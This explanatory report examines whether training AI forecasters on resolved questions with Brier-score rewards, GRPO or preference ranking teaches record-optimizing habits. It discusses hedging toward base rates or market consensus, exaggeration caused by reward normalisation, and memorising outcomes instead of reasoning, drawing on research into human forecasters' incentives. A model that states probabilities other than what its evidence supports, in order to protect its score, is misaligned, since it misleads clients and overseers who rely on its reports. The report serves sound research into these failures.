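# Whether training AI forecasters on resolved questions teaches record-optimizing habits

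## How AI forecasters are trained, and what a record-optimizing habit would be

An AI forecaster is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that estimates how likely future events are. Developers can train one on resolved questions, which have fixed criteria and known answers, by rewarding it for putting high probabilities on what happened. Anyone can compare the model's record over many questions with the records of human forecasters or with prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a bet works as a probability.

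A forecaster's good record can come from good judgement, but also in part from tendencies that protect its score, chiefly staying close to how often similar events usually happen and agreeing with what informed people already think. If training on resolved questions teaches those tendencies, they might persist when the model does work that will never be scored against outcomes, such as advising a company on whether to enter a market or a government on whether to sign a treaty.

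*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that accuracy on forecasting questions could certify a way of reasoning, which could then give AI systems defensible opinions on matters where companies now keep them neutral. The writer expects businesses to consult such systems before starting a new product line, but he also has doubts. When he asked two commercial forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, they answered 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is putting money and effort behind such a treaty, and he remained hopeful, guessing that the question lay outside what these systems are good at. The two numbers don't show whether he was right, because a low figure might be a sound reading of the evidence or might be what a forecaster gives to any proposal without precedent.

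Accuracy is an attractive credential because people can check it. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, gives forecasting as an example of work whose quality is fairly easy to judge, unlike, say, clarifying a concept. Forethought's earlier *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that an early track record could help people judge later how far to trust AI systems, but it expects no outcomes to train on for forecasts more than a year ahead. People already ask language models for personal and specialised advice, as *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out. Institutions have been less receptive to forecasters of any kind. *Bloomberg Terminals for the Rest of Us*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects the usual explanations, including that a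 past average means little to someone facing one high-stakes decision, and that strategy requires deciding what to do, which a forecast doesn't settle.

### One question from start to finish

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, include a sample question on whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. The writer of such a question has to define what counts, and here the rocket must leave the launchpad intact and under its own power before 11:59 pm Eastern time on 30 April. The question opened on 17 April, with a background note that SpaceX had received its launch licence three days earlier and that a frozen valve had stopped a first attempt.

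Next, the developer picks a pretend "today", perhaps 18 April, and the software gathers evidence by searching a news archive for articles published up to that day. A question of the form "will this happen by that date" resolves early only if the thing happens, so spacing the pretend days between opening and resolution would reveal the answer. Halawi and colleagues space theirs towards the official closing date instead.

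The model reads the articles, writes out its reasoning and states a probability, say 80%. Starship lifted off on 20 April, so the question resolved Yes, and a formula scores the 80% forecast against that outcome. A training algorithm then adjusts the model to make answers like its better-scoring ones more likely. The process repeats with other questions.

The forecasting company Mantic describes a full-sized version in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines. Its engineers trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. Software agents researched each question once before training, and the engineers stored the results, so training could change how the model weighed its evidence and what number it gave, but not what evidence it looked for. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues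 let the model search during training, so the reward also shapes how it searches. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends this kind of training to a series of dated forecasts on one event. Earlier work had mostly rewarded a single forecast on a single date.

Training on resolved questions depends on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has seen no training text. A model with a June 2024 cutoff has to predict the winner of a November 2024 election, but its developer can look up the result. Older events make poor training questions. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that a model that remembers the answer can earn its reward without improving its searching or reasoning. The outcomes of recent events can also leak. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish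 outcomes that got into the training text from later information that got into the evidence, for example through a news article that its publisher updated afterwards.

The cutoff also leaves developers with only a short stretch of history to train on. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic questions from a boom may do poorly in a downturn. Similarly, the base rates a model learns from a year or so of questions may be specific to that year.

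### Three ways of learning from outcomes

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model answers to imitate. Halawi and colleagues generated 73,632 pieces of forecasting reasoning and kept only those whose forecast scored better than the human crowd's. Because they worried that this would make the model overconfident, they also discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to make the training target. Suppose the crowd gives 60% and the event happens. A forecast of 70% beats the crowd and is close enough to keep, so it enters the training set as 65%. A forecast of 90% would have scored even better, but it is discarded for being too far from the crowd's. Training on examples selected this way encourages a model to stay near the consensus.

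Preference training shows the model pairs of answers and marks one of each pair as better. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two small models forecast thousands of questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model forecast each question twice, and the researchers ranked the two forecasts by closeness to the outcome. If the event did not happen, a forecast of 5% ranked above one of 10%. The ranking did not use human forecasts, so any tendency to forecast close to the market price would have to come from somewhere else, such as the news articles the models read.

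Outcome-based reinforcement learning trains a model on its own forecasts rather than on prepared answers. The model produces several forecasts for one question, each earns a reward based on how well it matched what happened, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Afifi and colleagues use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares the forecasts for the same question. Mantic's engineers use a closely related method and sampled eight forecasts at a time. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), led by Benjamin Turtel, was an early application to Polymarket questions. *Future-as-Label* (2026), also led by Turtel, gives a more general formulation in which the outcome alone supplies the reward and nobody annotates the reasoning steps.

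The worry about habits arises because a forecasting model is rewarded for a good number regardless of the reasoning behind it. In mathematics, by contrast, Lee and colleagues observe that a model can hardly reach the right answer without sound steps. Researchers disagree about which habits forecasting rewards encourage. Lee and colleagues expect models to drift towards 0% and 100%, while Xu and colleagues suggest that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage models to recite base rates. Some developers use a market-price reward, which rewards the model for matching the market price instead of the outcome, but Xu and colleagues note that prices introduce their own errors, including herding among traders.

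### Scores, base rates and consensus

The usual formula is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 80% forecast on Starship scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, but would have scored 0.64 if the rocket had stayed on the ground. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means a forecaster does best on average only by reporting its actual belief.

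Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, so about 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster puts at 70% happen. Sharpness is how far forecasts move from the base rate towards 0 or 1, where the base rate is how often events of a given class happen, ignoring the particulars of the case. A forecaster can be calibrated with no sharpness at all. Mantic's post illustrates this with a quarterly tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which 18.8% of the relevant questions resolved Yes. Mantic's engineers calculated that a forecaster who answered 18.8% to everything in the next quarter would have scored 22.3, about half of what their trained model achieved, on a scale where a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

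Consensus here means the market price, the crowd median or the prevailing expert view, and it is hard to beat. On Halawi and colleagues' test questions, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.149, against 0.208 for the best language model without a news search. Any of the models tested this way would have greatly improved its record by copying the crowd.

### When caution is a skill

A forecaster can be right to stay close to the base rate or the consensus. If 18.8% of some class of events happen and a forecaster knows nothing else about the case, 18.8% is the right answer, with an expected Brier score of about 0.15, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The same holds for matching an accurate market. Halawi and colleagues got their best overall results by averaging their system's forecast with the crowd's, giving the crowd four times the weight. Human forecasters treat weighing the consensus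 as a skill to practise. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Philipp Schoenegger and his co-authors showed models the crowd's median and asked them to balance the risk of giving it too little weight against the risk of relying on it too much.

A record-optimizing habit is a learned tendency that raises or protects a model's expected score without improving the judgement that the person being advised needs. The term doesn't imply that the model intends this, only that training made the pattern more likely because it scored well. For example, a model that repeats the market price gets the market's excellent score but gives no new information to a client who has already seen the price. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored slightly worse than the market consensus on one benchmark, so a model that copied the consensus would have outscored it. Yet combining the system's forecasts with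 the consensus beat the consensus alone, an improvement the copied forecasts could not have provided.

Learning to rely on base rates is harder to classify. Suppose a model reads too much into the news, so that events that seem 60% likely to it happen 40% of the time. Learning to say 40% in those cases improves its calibration. But training might instead teach it to move every forecast towards the base rate, which would help on typical questions and hurt on the rare ones where the evidence is strong and unusual. That would be hedging, which means reporting a probability closer to the base rate, or to 50%, than the available evidence warrants. People who pay for strategic advice often ask about these unusual cases.

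### Three tests for the evidence

A single question can't show whether a forecast sits nearer the base rate or the consensus than the evidence warrants, because the outcome reveals only a yes or a no and not the probability of interest, which Lee and colleagues call the hidden probability. A pattern can appear over many questions. Halawi and colleagues found that events their system put near 0 happened less often than it forecast, and events it put near 1 happened more often, so its forecasts were not extreme enough. Good calibration would not show that forecasts match the evidence, since a forecaster that always answers 18.8% can be well calibrated. An overly cautious forecast can come from an information gap, where the forecaster failed to find or use available evidence, or from a reporting gap, such as hedging, where its stated probability differs from what the evidence it gathered supports.

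A model may be cautious before anyone trains it to forecast, so its caution may not come from training on resolved questions. Halawi and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety training had made theirs hedge. A fair test therefore compares the same model before and after forecasting training, on the same questions with the same articles. Turtel and colleagues also trained a control copy on randomly ranked pairs, so that it saw the same material but could learn nothing from the outcomes. For one of their two models, the control's accuracy still improved, by about a third as much as the properly trained copy's. They suspect that the control had picked up information from the news articles. The same three-way comparison would also work for measuring how far forecasts are from the base rate or the market price.

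A record-optimizing habit learned in forecasting might carry over to strategic advice, even though nobody scores the advice. An adviser recommends one course of action over others, and the results of the options not taken are never observed. If a firm enters a market, nobody learns how it would have done by staying out. Researchers call it transfer when a trained behaviour appears on tasks outside the training. A direct test of transfer would give a model the same strategic problem before and after forecasting training. The trained version might lean towards the conventional option, or dismiss an unusual plan because few such plans succeed, even when the details of the case favour it. No published study appears to have made that comparison. Experiments on forecasts can show that a habit exists and that training produced it, but so far researchers can only infer its effect on advice from how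 other trained behaviours spread.

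## What scores and prizes reward in theory, and how human forecasters respond

Whether a forecaster gains by hedging depends on the reward. Meteorologists developed the first scores that reward honest probabilities in the 1950s, as Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues recount in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021). Economists and computer scientists have since worked out how prizes, careers and rivalry change which forecast benefits a forecaster most. They were writing about people, but the mathematics applies to any system that adjusts its answers to raise a reward. It can show which habits a reward would encourage, but not whether a model would keep them when giving strategic advice.

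### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The Brier score will be (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. Weighting the two by the forecaster's own belief gives the score it should expect:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term, q(1 − q), reflects how uncertain the event is and doesn't depend on the report. The term (p − q)² is the amount that reporting p instead of the belief q adds to the expected penalty. It is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by reporting q, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

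Some scores that look reasonable lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than the square of that distance, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%. Training with that penalty would teach a model to round every forecast to 0% or 100%. The Brier score is one of infinitely many proper scores. Another is the logarithmic score, which, as Lee and colleagues note, penalizes extreme errors more heavily.

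The Brier score penalizes hedging and exaggeration equally. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, reporting either 60% or 80% worsens the expected score by 0.01. In theory, a model that optimizes its expected Brier score has no reason to shift its forecasts from its beliefs, either towards the base rate or away from it.

### How small the penalty for hedging is

An average penalty of 0.01 is hard to see against the luck in individual outcomes. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 60% instead of 70% scores 0.16 instead of 0.09, which is 0.07 worse. If the event does not happen, the forecaster scores 0.36 instead of 0.49, which is 0.13 better. The hedged forecast therefore gets the better score on three questions out of ten.

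The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.09 on a single question, nine times the average difference. Averaging over independent questions reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of their number. It takes about 340 questions of this kind for the expected difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. A hedge of 5 percentage points makes the expected difference a quarter as large and takes more than 1,300 questions to detect, while a hedge of 20 points takes about 84.

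Many contests have too few questions to rank similar forecasters reliably. Lee and colleagues describe a Metaculus series that compares AI systems on roughly 300 questions, then compares a combination of the best systems with expert forecasters on about 100. Two versions of one system, identical except that the second hedged by 10 points, might well finish in the wrong order.

Training sets are larger. Over 10,000 questions, about the number Mantic used, the Brier penalty for a uniform 10-point hedge would be about eleven standard errors from zero, so training should be able to remove the hedge. A hedge that appears only on unusual questions is harder to remove. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 questions concern proposals without precedent, the evidence supports 30% on each, and the model forecasts 20% because proposals of that general kind succeed a fifth of the time. The hedge adds only 0.0001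 to the model's average Brier score over the whole set. Even on those 100 questions, the hedged forecasts would beat the honest ones about one time in nine by luck. Training can move a model in the right direction without statistical significance, since many small, noisy adjustments can add up. But these unusual questions provide much less signal than common ones, and strategic advice is often about similarly unusual cases.

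### Two ways to lose the same score

A proper score guarantees only that a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes, not that the belief is a good one. *AlphaBet* distinguishes the probability supported by all the evidence available on the forecast date, the probability supported by the evidence gathered, and the probability the forecaster states. The information gap is the difference between the first two, and the reporting gap is the difference between the last two. Under the Brier score, each gap adds its average square to the expected penalty.

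In an artificial example, half of a large set of events have a 90% chance of happening and the other half have a 10% chance, so the base rate is 50%. An informed forecaster can tell from the evidence which half each event belongs to, and an uninformed one cannot. The table gives the expected scores.

| Forecaster | What it reports | Expected Brier score | Information gap | Reporting gap | Calibrated? |
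|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 90% or 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Informed | 100% or 0% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Informed | 70% or 30% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.04 | No |
| Informed | Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 | Yes |
| Uninformed | Always 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0 | Yes |

Two forecasters who always say 50% have identical records, even if one is honestly ignorant and the other ignores good evidence. Telling them apart requires looking at what each one gathered, for example by giving its notes to another forecaster and seeing whether that forecaster does better.

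Partial hedging spoils calibration, because events that the forecaster puts at 70% happen 90% of the time. Retreating all the way to the base rate keeps calibration perfect, even if the forecaster does it on only some questions. Suppose an informed forecaster says 90% or 10% on the nine-tenths of its questions that are familiar, and gives the base rate of 50% on the rest. It would still be perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be 0.106, not far from the ideal 0.09. But a client who asked only unfamiliar questions would learn nothing beyond the base rate, and the average score and calibration curve that developers usually publish would give the client little warning of this.

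*AlphaBet* measures the reporting gap against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same material, so a model that finds the decisive article but misreads it has a gap, as does one that knows one thing and says another. A large gap therefore doesn't prove hedging. To show hedging, the stated probabilities must also fall consistently on the base-rate side of what the evidence supports.

*AlphaBet* proves that a model which maximizes its expected proper score also minimizes the sum of the two gaps, provided that no outcomes leak into the evidence. Only a model with neither gap reaches the maximum. Below the maximum, the score can improve because either gap shrinks, even if the other grows by a smaller amount. A developer therefore can't tell from a falling Brier score alone whether the model is finding more evidence, judging it better, or merely relying on base rates where it used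 to overreact.

### Reward without reasoning

Lee and colleagues list three difficulties of training forecasters. One, which they call the simple reward structure problem, is about how easily a model can earn reward. Once a question has resolved, a forecast nearer the outcome scores better, whether or not the evidence justified it. If an event happens, a model that said 95% for no good reason earns more reward than one that reasoned carefully to 75%.

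A proper score penalizes an unjustified 95% on average over fresh questions, because that forecast loses heavily when events fail to happen. But each training question has only one outcome, and a model may see the same question several times. Lee and colleagues explain the danger with coin flips. The correct forecast for a fair coin is 50%. If the coin in the training set landed heads, a model that has learned to forecast heads at 100% gets a perfect score of 0. Its expected score on the next flip is 0.5, twice the penalty for saying 50%. Memorizing the outcome therefore teaches a forecaster the wrong answer even to a question it trained on, whereas a model that memorizes the answer to an arithmetic problem will be right when the same problem comes up again.

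More data would help, but comparable events can be scarce. American presidential elections, for example, happen only every four years. Lee and colleagues also argue that a model that earns reward by making extreme forecasts loses the incentive to learn to search and reason. They propose adding rewards for things other than the main forecast. A second model could grade the reasoning, or the forecaster could answer related questions, such as whether a candidate will lead the October polls, since a model that understands an election should give sensible answers to several questions about it.

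This is an argument in a position paper, and it predicts overconfidence, the opposite of hedging. But its premise, that a model can earn reward without proper reasoning, also applies to a model that learns base rates. A model that sees each question only once can't memorize outcomes, and the easiest way for it to get a respectable score is to learn how often each kind of question resolves Yes. In Mantic's tournament calculation, giving the same forecast on every question earned about half of the trained model's score. Which shortcut a model takes probably depends on how often it sees each question and how easily it can sort questions into types. Either way, a score that rises during training is weak evidence that the model's reasoning has improved, and reasoning is most of what a person seeking strategic advice would want from it.

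### Prizes for finishing first

A proper score encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. Most people who forecast in public care about their rank. Witkowski and colleagues point out that organisers rarely pay forecasters according to their scores outside laboratories. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of "superforecaster" and a paid trip to a conference. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, ranks submitted models, and recruiters use the rankings to find people to hire.

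Awarding a prize for the best score can reward a forecaster for misreporting her beliefs. Suppose two forecasters predict one event, and the first believes it has an 80% chance while the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, her expected Brier score worsens by 0.0225, but she now wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

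Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about their own score and also want to beat someone else. They showed that such a forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In the example just given, the motive to win need not be strong, because a bonus worth 0.04 on the Brier scale would more than make up for the worse expected score from saying 95%. They also considered the case where both forecasters compete, and how a decision-maker should use the resulting forecasts. People whose beliefs are well calibrated can look overconfident in a contest, but a reader who understands their incentives can correct for the exaggeration instead of taking the numbers at face value.

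Contestants do sometimes tailor their forecasts to win prizes. Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict an American college basketball tournament, told the company that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues note that his submission was not his best estimate of the games, and that part of his effort went into predicting his rivals instead of basketball.

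Better rules can only partly solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without any element of chance can always make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. There are finitely many possible winners but infinitely many probabilities to report, so some changes to a report can't affect the result. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each might start with a 50% chance and gain or lose half the difference between their scores. The forecaster who believes 80% would then expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she is honest and 49.4% if she says 95%. For many independent events, the organiser can hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, that person is almost certain to be the most accurate forecaster.

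### When the leader hedges

Competition can produce hedging as well as exaggeration. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) states the more general principle that a contestant may accept a worse expected score in return for a more variable one. High variance helps a contestant who would otherwise lose, but it endangers one who is already likely to win, and hedging reduces that risk.

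*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to analyse this case over many events. It disproved the folklore that strategic misreporting fades away as contests grow longer and that the best forecasters can then simply be honest. The counterexample uses a set-up like the one in the table. One contestant knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while all the others know nothing and say 50%. The informed contestant can win more often by moving her forecasts halfway towards 50%, reporting 70% when she believes 90%.

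If she reports her true beliefs, she beats the uninformed contestants when more than 70% of the events turn out the way she thought more likely. If she hedges halfway, the threshold drops to 60%. Hedging lowers her expected score, but that score was already higher than she needed to beat them. Monroe and colleagues prove that in any contest with 32 or more events, however long, hedging by 20 points serves her better than any set of reports close to her true beliefs, as long as her rivals stay close to theirs.

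The incentive to hedge in this example is tiny, however, because an honest expert already wins about 99.9% of the time over 32 events, and hedging can add less than a tenth of a percentage point. Hedging matters more when the expert's advantage is small. Suppose she knows which outcome is more likely for each of 100 events, but with only 60% confidence, while her rivals still say 50%. If she reports 60%, she wins about 82% of the time. Reporting 55% raises that to about 94%, and reporting just over 50% raises it to about 97%, but then a reader can learn almost nothing from her forecasts except which side she favours.

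Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report something close to their beliefs when each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about what the other will say. A geopolitical tournament of moderate length may meet these conditions. They would not hold on a leaderboard where one system is comfortably ahead and can see roughly what the others forecast. That system would protect its place by moving towards the consensus, which is a record-optimizing habit.

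### Forecasting for a reputation

Professional forecasters work for employers and clients who try to judge their skill from a limited number of forecasts. They seldom enter contests with published rules. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting*, compared the two situations in theory and found that these push forecasts in opposite directions.

In their account of reputation, the market sees a forecast, later sees the outcome, and infers how well informed the forecaster was. Suppose everyone initially expects economic growth of 2%. An economist's private research points to 4%, and because that research is only as reliable as the common expectation, her honest forecast is 3%. A market that expects honesty can infer from her 3% that her research pointed to 4%. But she thinks growth will probably be 3%, so research pointing to 4% will probably look mistaken.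 She would rather the market believe her research pointed to 3%, which is what it would infer from a forecast of 2.5%. That forecast is closer to the initial expectation than her evidence warrants, which is hedging as defined here.

The result holds only if the market is naive. If the market understands the incentive, it adjusts for it, and simple shading no longer works. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that forecasts then become imprecise without leaning in either direction, much as "above average" is less precise than 3%. The audience loses information whether or not the market is naive. In their winner-take-all contest, by contrast, forecasts differ from one another too much. Contestants with similar starting expectations crowd together, so one who is right with a forecast away from the crowd has fewer rivals for the prize.

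In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. Participants acting as reporters wanted evaluators to think they were well informed, and the evaluators checked each report against the truth. The experimenters varied how uncertain the truth was beforehand and what evaluators believed about the reporters' honesty. As the theory predicts, reporters reported honestly more often when the truth was more uncertain beforehand.

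Suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and a reporter receives a hint that is right 70% of the time. Even after a hint that the event will happen, its probability is only about 21%. A reporter who must answer yes or no and wants to be right will therefore say no, suppressing the hint. If the event happened half the time, she would pass the hint on. The incentive to give the usual answer is strongest when the base rate is furthest from 50%, as it is for unprecedented treaties and unusual business plans. An advantage of asking forecasters for probabilities is that she could answer 21% and keep the information.

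### What happens to stock analysts

Stock analysts provide a natural test of these theories because employers can compare their published earnings forecasts with actual results and with other analysts' forecasts. Kubik and Hong (2000), in *Measuring the Career Concerns of Security Analysts*, found that high-status brokerage houses were more likely than others to dismiss analysts after poor forecasts. They also found that analysts who kept their jobs after a poor run were more likely to lose responsibility for large or widely followed companies. Accuracy therefore mattered to analysts' careers, as it would under a proper score.

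In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. After controlling for accuracy, they were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those that departed from the consensus. Analysts early in their careers therefore had a reason unrelated to accuracy to stay near the consensus.

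The employers may have been reasonable. An employer who has seen only a few dozen forecasts can't measure accuracy well, for the same reason that it takes hundreds of questions to detect a small hedge. But the employer can immediately see how far a forecast is from the consensus, and when the consensus is usually good, a newcomer who often departs from it may well be less skilled. The study was also observational, so bold analysts may have differed in other ways that their employers noticed. Whatever the employers' reasons, an analyst who understood the pattern would have hedged.

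Forecasters' careers can also benefit from bias in one direction. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, include bias alongside reputation and contests in one model of forecasters' behaviour. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, compared analysts' earnings forecasts with their later job moves. Accurate analysts were more likely to move up to prestigious firms, but at a given level of accuracy, so were analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus. When an analyst's own firm had underwritten a company's stock, and so had an interest in selling it, job moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

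These findings may not apply directly to AI, because earnings forecasts are single figures rather than probabilities, and the studies link analysts' forecasts to their careers without observing what each analyst privately believed. They do show that the people who judge forecasters often reward something besides accuracy. Clients have even less evidence of whether strategic advice is accurate, so an adviser's reputation must rest more on how sensible the advice looks at the time. That seems likely to strengthen the incentive to conform, though none of the analyst studies measured this.

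### Choosing which forecasts count

A proper score gives forecasters their best expected result on a question they have to answer when they report what they believe. If they can choose which questions to answer, though, they can improve their average by skipping difficult ones. An honest forecaster expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.25 on an event with an even chance and 0.0475 on one with a 95% chance. If half the questions are of each kind, answering all of them gives an average of about 0.15. Skipping the difficult half lowers the average to 0.0475 without any improvement in judgement. Tournaments can prevent this by scoring skipped questions or by comparing forecasters only on questions that both answered.

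Audiences can make a related mistake by judging forecasters mainly on what they predicted before extreme events, a habit that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues examined in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Suppose a financial crisis has a 5% chance of occurring each year. A forecaster who says 5% every year has an expected Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), while an alarmist who says 90% every year has one of 0.77. If people look only at years with a crisis, the alarmist scores 0.01 and the good forecaster 0.90. Lerch and colleagues explain that selecting cases by their outcomes breaks the assumptions behind ordinary scoring methods and discredits skilful forecasters when events are hard to predict.

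Their analysis also implies that a fair test for record-optimizing habits has to choose its questions by what was known beforehand, and include unlikely events that didn't happen. If the test only collects surprising events that did happen, a trained model that gave them low probabilities will look overcautious, but so would any good forecaster, because events that deserve a 5% probability sometimes happen.

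### Which of these incentives a model meets in training

Outcome-based reinforcement learning with a Brier reward comes closest to rewarding each forecaster according to its own score. In its simplest form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, so a forecast earns credit for how much better it scored than the average but, unlike in a contest, gets no prize for coming first. *AlphaBet* shows that, for a given body of evidence, this subtraction leaves the average direction of learning unchanged, although a further rescaling step in standard GRPO can distort it. In theory, the plain version creates no lasting push towards hedging or exaggeration.

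Preference training, as Turtel and colleagues used it, contains a rank incentive, because the forecast closer to the outcome wins whatever the margin. If the true chance is 70%, a forecast of 80% will beat an honest 70% on seven questions out of ten. Taken alone, such comparisons favour exaggeration. Halawi and colleagues' rule of keeping only forecasts that beat the crowd has a similar tendency, though their 15-point limit restrains it. Rank can also matter after training, when a developer tries many versions of a model and releases the one that finishes highest on a leaderboard. If the versions differ in how much they hedge, the developer will select for whatever degree of hedging happened to win, even if the model has no information about the contest.

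Reputation has no direct counterpart in a reward calculated by formula from the outcome, because the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the forecaster's talent. A similar incentive could arise if a second model graded the reasoning, as Lee and colleagues propose. A grader without access to the true probability may give higher scores to arguments that sound like prevailing expert opinion, and the forecaster would then learn to produce them. A reward based on market prices would also push the forecaster toward prevailing opinion, even without a grader. Language models also learn from text written by analysts, economists and officials who had careers to protect, and may have picked up some of their caution before any forecasting training.

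It is mostly developers who choose the questions. Lee and colleagues report that Halawi's team removed markets with too few participants and questions that a language model classified as subjective. Both filters make the training signal cleaner, but they also concentrate training on events with clear criteria and an active crowd, where the consensus is likely to be good and staying near it is often correct. A company's choice between two untested strategies usually has neither clear criteria nor an active crowd. A model trained on the filtered questions can learn how far to trust a well-informed crowd, but it gets little practice at recognizing when no such crowd exists.

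## Reward designs that push forecasts towards extremes, non-answers or the market price

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast gets the best score on average. But the training algorithm converts each score into a correction to the model, and that conversion can favour a different forecast. The developer also chooses whether to compare the forecast with an outcome, a written answer or a market price. Researchers have tried several of these designs, and some have changed one part while keeping the rest fixed. Their experiments tested forecasts rather than strategic advice, so they can show only which habits a model might carry over to giving such advice. One common setting teaches models to exaggerate, which is nearly the opposite of hedging.

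### How GRPO turns a score into a correction

Standard GRPO calculates each forecast's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the forecast's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Training makes forecasts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

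Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the model's three forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%. If the event happens, their Brier penalties are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.04. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.36, 0.49 and 0.64. The table shows each forecast's advantage before the division, then its average advantage over many such questions with and without the division.

| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average without division | Average with division |
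|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.063 | +0.137 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 70% | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 80% | +0.057 | −0.143 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

The division gives a forecast of 80% the best average, instead of the honest 70%. This happens because the three penalties vary more when the event doesn't happen (a standard deviation of 0.114) than when it does (0.049). Dividing by these standard deviations puts both cases on the same scale, so the occasional large loss from saying 80% no longer outweighs the frequent small gains.

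*AlphaBet* gives the general rule for a model forecasting from fixed evidence. In a large group, dividing by the spread of rewards has the same effect as changing each outcome's probability. The new probabilities are the true probabilities, each divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, 0.7 divided by 0.049 is about 14.3, and 0.3 divided by 0.114 is about 2.6. The first is about 84% of the total, so training pushes the model towards 84% although its evidence supports 70%.

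The target moves again as the model approaches it. When the forecasts cluster tightly, the Brier formula implies that the odds of the new target are the odds supported by the evidence multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the evidence supports 70% and the current forecast is also 70%, both odds are 7 to 3, so the new target is 49 to 9, or 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target becomes 93%, and once they reach 93%, it becomes 97%. Unless the evidence supports exactly 50%, the process stops only near 0% or 100%.

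The same arithmetic can distort forecasts for unusual proposals. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance for an unprecedented plan, but the model forecasts about 10% because similar plans seldom succeed. A properly working Brier reward would pull the forecast up towards 30%, but the division lowers the target to about 4.5%, so training moves the forecast further from what the evidence supports. An observer might conclude that the model had learned to rely too heavily on low base rates, when the training algorithm had exaggerated its existing bias towards low forecasts.

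With three or more outcomes, the target can move in other directions. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's forecasts all give the second candidate 30%, but give the first 45%, 50% or 55% and the third whatever remains. Because the forecasts agree about the second candidate, their rewards are closest together when that candidate wins. The rule then gives targets of about 38%, 53% and 8%, which makes the second candidate the favourite. *AlphaBet* proves that the division sharpens a forecast whenever rewards vary less for more likely outcomes. Otherwise, it may flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another.

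This rule is exact only when every forecast in a group uses the same evidence, as in Mantic's set-up, where software gathered the evidence before training began. When a model does its own searches, each attempt may find different articles, so the rule is only approximate.

### What happened when researchers removed the division

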